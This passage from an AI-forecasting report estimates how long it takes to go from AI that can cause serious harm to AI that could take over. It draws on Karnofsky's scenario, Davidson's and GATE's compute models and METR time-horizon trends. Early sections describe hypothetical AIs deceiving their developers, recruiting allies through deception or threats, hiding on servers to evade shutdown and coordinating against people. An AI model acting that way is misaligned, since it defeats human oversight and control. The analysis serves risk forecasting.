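His argument rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumes a training run of 10^30 arithmetic operations and an AI that uses 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could afterwards run

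10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million copies

for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which would increase their numbers further.

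People could try to switch off the AIs' servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for this by using honest offers, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs might also deceive the company that runs them into thinking its computers are doing ordinary work. Once they had somewhere safe to operate, they could develop weapons, build robots and break into the systems that control other people's equipment.

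The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky used a low estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy. The central estimate in the report he was using is ten times higher and gives about 32 million copies. He also assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, after years of growth in computing power. If it arrives sooner, the training run will probably be smaller. Even with his low estimate, the computing power for a training run a thousand times smaller would run only about 320,000 copies. A company could add chips that it uses for other purposes, but an early arrival still weakens the argument based on the number of copies.

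A large population of AIs may also be less useful than it sounds. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the EA Forum, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain industries. It still treats Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible and not very dependent on such large numbers. This seems right, because a few million capable, well-hidden AIs with money and human allies would be a serious opponent.

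Karnofsky makes a good case that takeover doesn't require superintelligence, but he doesn't show that the first human-level AI could take over as soon as it is built. His AIs first have to multiply, earn money and find somewhere safe from shutdown, which takes time and gives people chances to notice. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The comparison doesn't settle who would win, since governments have put down many revolutions.

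### Does takeover require robots and factories?

The opposing view is that AIs can't disempower humanity while people do the physical work that keeps AIs running. Greenblatt's "AI stack + conflict parity" milestone suits this view. It covers the industries that AI depends on and everything involved in winning wars, from cyberattacks to logistics. AI reaches it when firing all the people in those fields would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. His median date was late 2034, compared with early 2031 for AI research parity.

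AIs at this milestone would be roughly a match for people who had only the AI of 2020, if neither side had the other's help. However, people would control the factories, weapons and power stations at the start of a war with AIs. Reaching the milestone therefore does not guarantee a takeover, and AIs that already controlled much of that equipment might take over before reaching it.

Estimates of when AI could do without people differ by decades. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

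Lee's main evidence is how slowly robots have spread even when they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about delivery robots that seemed ready to appear on every pavement. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks human hands are far better than robotic ones, and that robots will be uneconomic if they need a repair every week. Even with a good prototype, he would expect producing hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Chip factories also depend on know-how that workers have never written down.

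Cotra replies that control software limits robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. She argues that companies have good reason to train AI on the tasks that limit chip production, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by inventing small, self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

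Current production figures support Lee's view, although they are changing fast. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that humanoid robot production is tiny and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because few of the machines can do useful work. Production is growing faster than it did for many other products at a similar stage, but growth from a few hundred units to a few thousand is weak evidence about growth to millions.

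Self-sufficiency matters most if takeover means extinction, because AIs that killed everyone would have to maintain themselves, while AIs that ruled over living people could use human labour. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could support a takeover.

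Lee thinks AIs that could direct people through cameras and earpieces would still need far more than a thousand workers, probably tens of millions. He hopes people would refuse to live like that. But workers in mines and power stations already do their jobs for wages, often without knowing who owns the business. Their labour gives humanity leverage only if they realise what is happening and are willing to stop work together. A general definition of the takeover threshold therefore shouldn't require full self-sufficiency, though dependence on people would make takeover harder.

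### Capability, takeover and the point of no return

Some disagreements about dates are really about what kind of event the forecaster has in mind. Mowshowitz lists six things that "timelines" can measure the time until:

- somebody develops an AI system with particular capabilities
- AI has some given effect on the physical world
- human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, which he calls the Point of No Return
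- AI has taken over AI research and people are no longer meaningfully involved
- AIs have visibly taken over and are clearly in charge
- everyone is dead

The interval ends when AI becomes able to disempower humanity, the first item on the list. That can be much more likely than an actual takeover. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, but puts the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10%.

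The point of no return could come before or after AI becomes able to take over. If some AIs control servers that nobody can find, people may already have lost their last chance to stop them, even if the AIs are still too weak to defeat a government. Conversely, an AI could be strong enough to take over while its developers still have time to discover the danger and switch it off. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so the point of no return might be hard to date even in hindsight.

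The point of no return may be the more important deadline for people working on AI control, because safety measures introduced after it are useless. It is also harder to forecast than a capability, because it depends on what companies and governments do.

### Why the threshold is relative

The same model might be able to take over in one situation but not in another. A thousand copies inside a closely watched laboratory are much less dangerous than a hundred million copies that run businesses and fly military drones. Some milestones already account for the number of copies. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, defines a superhuman coder as an AI that is as good as the best human coder, works faster, and is cheap enough for its owner to run many copies.

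The access AIs have may matter as much as how many there are. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to give AIs control of more and more equipment because it is profitable or useful, which would lower the threshold for a takeover. Keeping deployment small would not remove the danger, since a single AI that escaped onto rented or hacked servers could copy itself and would face few rival AIs.

Whether AIs could disempower humanity also depends on whether they act together. If companies and governments run AIs with different goals, some may report or resist an attempted takeover by the others. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power is no protection if AIs in general share goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to coordinate. Kokotajlo suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that they might, because if a handful of companies each run a million copies of one to three leading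 models, only about ten minds are really making the decisions. Having so many copies of the same model could also help defenders, because developers who found a dangerous flaw in one copy would know to look for it in all the others.

Defences such as secure software, protection against model theft, and trustworthy AIs that watch for attacks raise the level of capability an AI would need to take over. Christiano considers security at the leading AI companies too weak, and warns that if a company held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, the model or the methods for building it could well leak. Defences can also improve faster than AI does, in which case an AI that could once have taken over would no longer be able to.

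Two forecasters could agree on when AI will match top experts and still disagree by years about when it could take over, because estimating the second date from the first requires assumptions about deployment and defence.

### Which milestones stand in for takeover

Each model milestone that stands in for a finishing line brings its own assumption.

| Finishing line | Closest milestone | What the substitution assumes |
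|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher, or 99% automation of AI research | It soon produces AI with the other skills that takeover requires, and nobody stops it |
| AI that matches top experts at all cognitive work | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks | Enough copies run, act together and gain access to money and equipment |
| Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Greater intelligence makes up for having few robots or weapons at first |
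| AI that could overthrow a major government | Usually superintelligence, as no takeoff model includes this line | AIs that defeat one government can overcome the rest |
| AI that can run its own hardware and power | AI production adequacy | AIs cannot take over while they depend on human workers |

Several of these matches are loose. METR's simple model ends at 99% automation of AI research, which doesn't directly measure ability in other fields. The Full Takeoff Model, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, ends when AI can readily do all the cognitive tasks in the 2020 economy, which is easier than beating top experts. AI production adequacy also falls slightly short of self-sufficiency, because it requires only some output, while a growing AI population has to make hardware faster than it wears out.

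The assumption that research ability soon leads to every other ability may be wrong. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether research has real value, a skill that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. In this version, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as the AI's other research skills. Skills such as political judgement are also hard to measure, so they could lag too.

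Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the most reasonable single stand-in for the takeover threshold. AI at that level would have the skills that Karnofsky's argument calls for, so we would not have to infer them from its research ability. The real threshold probably comes somewhat later, since the AIs would still have to spread and gain access to resources. Superintelligence is a better choice for anyone who expects strong defences or little cooperation between AIs. The production milestones are a better choice for those who think AIs must first control their own factories. On Cotra's April dates, using those milestones would make the interval about six years.

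## What compute-centric models imply

If an AI's abilities depend mainly on how much effective compute went into training it, the harm threshold and the takeover threshold are two points on a single scale. The interval is the distance between them divided by how fast training runs grow. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is the most detailed model of this kind. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. With growth rates from 2025 and a start in 2026, the same approach gives an interval of roughly two to six years. It could be under a year if full automation is much easier than that range assumes, or as long as ten years if it is much harder.

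### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson measures a training run by how much computation it would have needed with the algorithms of 2020. The effective compute of the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. He took this estimate from an earlier report by Cotra, which compared AI training with the computation that brains and evolution perform. He estimates about 10^32 operations for AI able to do 20% of those tasks. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

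The percentages weight each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting it to the work would be profitable and take less than a year. Both milestones also require enough computing power to run AIs in place of everyone who does those tasks. AI at the 20% mark could add around $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson thinks AI at the 100% mark could very likely disempower humanity permanently, so that milestone is close to the takeover threshold.

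The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude.

Differences in human brain size suggest a smaller gap. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times as large is about 24 such steps away, or roughly 110 points, which the report treats as enough to cross the gap. If training computation rises with the square of a model's size, a model ten times as large needs a run 100 times as large, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. The weakness of this argument is that AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A calculator can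 multiply seven-digit numbers, which somebody with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI may therefore learn many easy tasks long before the last hard ones, which would widen the gap. But AI that can do only part of a job is hard to fit into that job, so companies may not find it useful until shortly before it can do the whole job, which would narrow the gap.

The other half of the calculation is how fast training runs grow. With people doing all the research, Davidson expected the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would fall to 0.4 once companies could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips devoted to one run. At an average of about 0.5, four orders of magnitude would take eight years. The estimate rises to twelve years with some bottlenecks that this simple version leaves out.

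Automation then brings the figure down to five. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in AI research. The researchers move to the other half, so twice as many people work on each remaining task, and output doubles. AI can also do its own half in far greater quantity than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. If AI does a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor of between

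1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. The extra research improves algorithms and chips, and a richer economy spends more on training. The next models then automate more tasks, so most of the acceleration comes late.

Diminishing returns work against this. Davidson's fit to past data implies that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms, while each doubling for hardware research yields about five doublings in computation per dollar. Software researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could hold them back no matter how many AIs are helping.

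Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he used a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, which coded the model, reports the results of 10,000 runs. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. These figures exclude runs where full automation does not arrive by 2100. The median is below five years partly because runs where full automation is easy leave no room for a large gap between the 20% and 100% marks. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so research is already moving fast when AI reaches the 20% mark.

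Davidson's personal estimate has the same median but a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He gives about a 6% chance of a large, sudden jump in ability around the human level. He also expects delays that the model omits, such as the time it takes to gather data, deploy AI and move people to new jobs.

The most important input is the amount of computation that full automation requires. When Davidson lowered the median estimate from 10^36 to 10^31, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years. Easier automation leaves less room for a gap, and companies can cross a small gap quickly by putting more of their existing chips into a single training run. The size of the gap is the next most important input, followed by how much efficiency research loses when more people or AIs work on it at once.

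### Reading the interval from the model

The 20% and 100% marks are conventions, and the *Takeoff speeds report* explains that any two abilities can replace them as long as each corresponds to some amount of training computation. For the interval between serious harm and takeover, the harm threshold replaces the 20% mark and the takeover threshold replaces the 100% mark.

Suppose training AI that could take over requires four orders of magnitude more compute than training AI that can cause serious harm. If training compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the interval between them is four years. If automated research doubles that growth rate halfway through the four orders of magnitude, the last two take one year instead of two, and the interval is three years.

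The table moves the harm threshold while leaving the takeover threshold, and the point where progress speeds up, where they were.

| Position of the harm threshold | Distance to takeover threshold, in orders of magnitude | Years at constant speed | Years if speed doubles for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude lower | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| One lower | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| As in the example | 4 | 4 | 3 |
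| One higher | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two higher | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the harm threshold by one order of magnitude adds a year to the interval whether or not progress later speeds up, because the added part comes early, when progress is still slow. Raising the takeover threshold by the same amount adds a year if progress stays at a constant speed, but only half a year if its speed has doubled by then. So when AI progress is accelerating, an error in the harm threshold changes the interval more than an equal error in the takeover threshold.

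### Is 20% of tasks a fair stand-in for serious misuse?

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. There is little reason to expect AI to become dangerous at that same point, so the interval may differ from his takeoff. Very few people earn a living by growing pathogens or breaking into networks, so these skills have almost no weight in a measure based on wages. AI could pass 20% by handling correspondence, bookkeeping and customer service without being much use to an attacker. It could also give an attacker serious help before it can do much of the world's paid work.

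Cyberattacks probably come before the 20% mark. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists features that make a task easier for AI, including plentiful training data and answers that are easy to check. Hacking has both, since there is plenty of code to learn from and it's easy to test whether a program breaks. Attackers can also tolerate much more failure than employers can, because they may only need to get in once. Claude Mythos Preview completed its simulated takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts, a success rate that would be far too low for bookkeeping software but could be enough for an attacker.

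Laboratory biology has fewer of these advantages, which fits the weak results of the 2025 novice trial. Practical help with pathogens could therefore come near the 20% mark or later. Advice for trained biologists, who can do the laboratory work themselves, could come much earlier.

Davidson acknowledges that his model can't directly date specific dangerous abilities, such as superhuman persuasion, though he thinks they may be correlated with things it can date. The same is true of help with weapons, so the 20% mark is best treated as one possible position for the harm threshold. If cyber uplift arrives two orders of magnitude of compute before that mark, and compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the interval for cyberattacks is about two years longer than takeoff.

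Visible economic change would be an even worse starting signal. Davidson's milestones concern what AI could do, and companies may take years to put it to use. He expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implies. The AI that could kill everyone might even come first.

### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model places a similar account of AI progress inside a model of the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a loop in which investment increases effective compute, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Once training runs reach a certain size, that share rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude:

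share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude crossed ÷ size of the gap)

The default settings put the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 operations and full automation at 10^36.5, almost eleven orders of magnitude higher. The gap covers 55% of that distance, or about six orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude automates another 15% of tasks. At one order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take six years, compared with four for Davidson's gap.

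The wider gap isn't strong evidence for a longer interval. Epoch AI had little data on it and chose the default partly by assuming that AI would begin to automate much more work after another decade of growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project points out that both models also base their requirement for full automation on Cotra's biological comparisons. If those comparisons are wrong, so are both models. GATE's 100% automation also includes physical work, although the model contains no robots, so its endpoint is nominally further away than Davidson's.

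The two models differ most in how they treat investment. Davidson sets the growth rates of investment himself, and raises them once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and the world "wakes up" to AI's value. In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows what AI will be worth chooses the level of investment that maximises people's consumption over time. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, so the planner spends vast sums early to automate it sooner.

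Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The figure was still around 15% when they allowed for investors who doubt that full automation is possible and who can't capture all the benefits of research. They can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. An interval from GATE's default run would therefore be too short to the extent that it depends on such spending.

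Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) projects much slower automation with more cautious settings. According to its announcement, even modest returns to research let the world gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The main economic gains arrive over roughly ten years as automation spreads. If the harm threshold lies near the start of that process, the interval is about a decade. But Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, and trusts the general patterns far more than the numbers.

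GATE will also overestimate the interval if a software feedback loop happens, because the model in practice excludes one. By default, better algorithms can add only four or five orders of magnitude, so more than half of the distance to full automation has to come from more and better chips. Potlogea and Ho note that, in the model, algorithms could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000% a year.

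In GATE, an AI can make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer when somebody uses it. By default, a hundredfold increase in running computation replaces a tenfold increase in training computation, up to about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. A well-funded group could therefore cross the harm threshold first, by getting serious help from a model that is too weak to help an amateur on a small budget. The $100,000 attack on the HAWK signature scheme shows what a large budget can buy. AIs attempting a takeover could also use more running computation, and if this lowered both thresholds by the same amount, the distance between them would not change.

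### The calculation with newer inputs

Davidson's assumptions about the speed of progress were cautious even in 2023. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one to two years. *GATE* cites studies that found a doubling time of 9 to 16 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that efficiency was doubling in less than eight months and that effective compute was growing by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Davidson's 0.4 to 0.7.

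Investment also grew quickly. In 2023, Davidson estimated that investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars. *GATE* estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 was in the progress of model capabilities. It therefore doesn't directly give a new growth rate for effective compute, but it suggests that the 2025 pace is not too high.

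At 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, crossing Davidson's gap of four would take about 3.5 years without help from automation, rather than eight. In his simulations, automation shortened the crossing about 2.5-fold, which would reduce it to around a year and a half. This estimate is calculated from his results rather than from a new run of the model, but it is close to the 1.7 years he got when he assumed that full automation is easier.

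To calculate the interval, we also need to know where the AI of 2026 lies on Davidson's scale. If the effective compute of the largest training run kept growing at its 2025 rate, by the middle of 2026 it would be about 50 times GATE's figure for the start of 2025. Converting to 2020 algorithms multiplies this by between 13 and 240, depending on how fast algorithms improved from 2020 to 2025. The result is around 10^29 operations, give or take perhaps one order of magnitude. If AI crossed the harm threshold in 2026, the threshold is near that point or somewhat below it.

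The table gives the resulting intervals for three possible training requirements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects the slower pace, fivefold yearly growth, as an average over the following decade. The rows with automation assume that progress becomes 2.5 times as fast after AI passes the 20% mark. All the intervals are this report's own calculations.

| | Full automation at 10^31 | At 10^33 | At 10^36 |
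|---|---|---|---|
| 20% mark | About 10^28 | About 10^30 | About 10^32 |
| Distance from the harm threshold, in orders of magnitude | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Years at the 2025 pace | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Years at the slower pace | 2.9 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Years at the 2025 pace, with automation | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Years at the slower pace, with automation | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

The low requirement implies that the AI of 2026 could already take over more than 20% of paid cognitive work with a year or less of adaptation, which is a strong claim given how little of most jobs AI can do unaided. The high requirement implies that AI still needs a thousand times more effective compute to reach 20%. This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's view in April 2026 that AI might already be able to make some progress in AI research without people. The middle column seems the most reasonable, and gives an interval of two to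 three years with automation or roughly four to six without it.

These figures end at AI that can do the cognitive work of the 2020 economy. If takeover requires superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would arrive less than a year later.

### Objections to the method

Effective compute may not be a single scale. *GATE* acknowledges that some new algorithms only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new abilities possible. Some steps in training have to happen one after another, so extra chips don't speed them up. The paper cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Neither model includes the supply of training data, and good data for physical tasks may be especially expensive.

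Epoch AI replies that performance has followed training computation very closely, and that few other factors predict AI progress as well as computation does. Davidson adds that rising investment and automation would also increase the supply of data, although that supply, unlike computation, isn't already doubling every one to three years.

This defence works better for the takeover threshold, which requires broad ability, than for the harm threshold. A developer could make a model much better at hacking, or much worse at virology, by changing the training data, with almost no change in effective compute. So the harm threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of effective compute. Starting from the models that gave serious help in 2026 reduces this problem, because their abilities already reflect their developers' choices of data and training.

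Another objection is that the task shares are guesses, and Davidson largely agrees. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He chose it as a value between 5%, which could come from a single success such as self-driving cars, and 50%, at which AI might already be transforming the world. Nobody can yet measure these shares directly, and the economy keeps creating new tasks that a list from 2020 leaves out. He therefore tries many values to see which conclusions hold. One conclusion that holds is that takeoff is unlikely to last for decades unless full automation is extremely hard. The percentiles deserve less trust because he also guessed the input ranges.

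One argument for a longer interval is that AI took decades to go from amateur to world-champion level in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson accepts that this is a reason to doubt any forecast that AI will cross the human range in most valuable work within ten years. Part of his answer is that investment in those games grew more slowly and AI wasn't speeding up its own development. The *Takeoff speeds report* also estimates that going from an intermediate amateur to the best Go player in the world takes only one to three orders of magnitude of training computation. Cognitive work as a whole is far more varied than Go, so its range is surely wider. But at the 2025 pace, and with no help from automation, crossing that range would take a decade only if it spanned about eleven orders of magnitude.

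## What extrapolating task length implies

Compute-centric models track the inputs to AI development, so forecasters who use them have to guess which abilities will result. Time horizons measure abilities directly, at least in software, and offer a second way to estimate the interval. This method counts the doublings between the horizon of the AI that crossed the harm threshold and a horizon chosen for the takeover threshold. On METR's trends, AI goes from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 to a horizon of one work month in about 1.4 to 2 years, and to one work year in about 2.6 to 4 years. The takeover horizon is hard to choose because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it could take over.

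### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a software developer a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

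METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a success rate of 50% when t equals h, and 80% when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

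An AI with a two-hour horizon may reliably succeed on some two-hour tasks and reliably fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

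### The trend since 2019

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 130.8 days for models released since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161, and 88.6 days for models released since 2024. At these three rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
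|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The figures for the first four models predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

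A new set of tasks followed in November, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

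### From doublings to years

If the doubling time is constant, the interval is

interval = doubling time × log2(end horizon ÷ start horizon)

Going from 12 hours to a work month of 167 hours multiplies the horizon by 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). At 130.8 days per doubling, that takes 497 days, or 1.4 years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trends to the same work month and to a work year of 2,000 hours. It describes the resulting dates as extrapolations, not as forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

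The table applies the formula starting from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Claude Opus 4, which was the first model Anthropic released with stronger safeguards against biological weapons. METR publishes the doubling times, and the formula gives the years.

| Start | End | Doublings | Years at 196 days | Years at 130.8 days | Years at 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | Work month | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
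| 12 hours, February 2026 | Work year | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 101 minutes, May 2025 | Work month | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 101 minutes, May 2025 | Work year | 10.2 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

On the 130.8-day trend, starting from the May 2025 model makes the interval about a year longer than starting from the model released nine months later. The horizon doubled nearly three times in those nine months, faster than the trend, so a calculation made in May 2025 would have put the work-month horizon too late. Kwa and colleagues probably also put it too late. They extrapolated to a date between late 2028 and early 2031, while the 12-hour figure and the two slower trends now give mid-2027 to early 2028.

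The November figures are consistent with this. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon when it came out in September 2026, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach one work month around April 2027 and one work year around May 2028. Dating serious help to September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their firmest judgements, would make the interval 7 to 20 months.

The estimated interval is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the horizons. An error of a factor of two in a horizon changes the interval by one doubling time, which is a little over four months on the 130.8-day trend, whereas the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole interval.

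### Which horizon would be enough for takeover?

A work month and a work year are round numbers, and no experiment connects either to the ability to disempower humanity. A takeover would presumably involve projects that take people years, but an AI may not need a time horizon of years to carry them out.

Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are easier to split up than short ones. Several people couldn't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can plan a month-long software project, divide the work and finish sooner than one person would. If year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AIs that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs acting as managers and others doing the pieces.

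Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project still benefit from understanding the whole project, and breaking six months of work into clean pieces could take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If 80 hours were enough for takeover as well, the interval from February 2026 would be about one year on the 130.8-day trend.

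Requiring more reliability lengthens the estimate. AIs that failed at half of the steps in a takeover would probably get caught, so the 80% horizon may be the better guide, and even that is a low standard for a secret operation. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches a work month 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. That adds about ten months on the faster trend and 15 on the slower one. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gave a ratio closer to ten, though other reasonable curves give a considerably smaller one.

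The starting horizon in the table shows what Claude Opus 4 could do when Anthropic became worried, not the length of task at which AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic added safeguards to the model because of concerns about biology, but the 101 minutes mostly measure its ability to do software work. A later model with a much longer horizon but little knowledge of pathogens would be less help to someone growing one.

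### Cyberattacks on the same scale

Time horizons should be more informative about cyberattacks, but METR's tasks mix cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning, so the headline figure doesn't measure hacking alone. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

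A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of AI's time horizon for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, a task that takes a human expert 20 hours. If its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as METR's curves for recent models, this result corresponds to a 50% horizon of about five to seven and a half hours. One task can't establish a horizon, but the result suggests that in April 2026, AI's horizon was somewhat shorter for long attacks than for software in general. Starting from this shorter horizon would add about one doubling to the interval.

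A doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would be most useful for estimating when AI could cause serious harm. The time from then until AI could take over depends on which of the skills needed for takeover arrives last, and that is unlikely to be hacking.

### The test is running out of hard tasks

Few of METR's older tasks are hard enough to separate the best models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. That set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

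Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices change the result. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning problems that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

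Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans add more noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be shorter than estimated, which probably inflates the time horizons of the best models.

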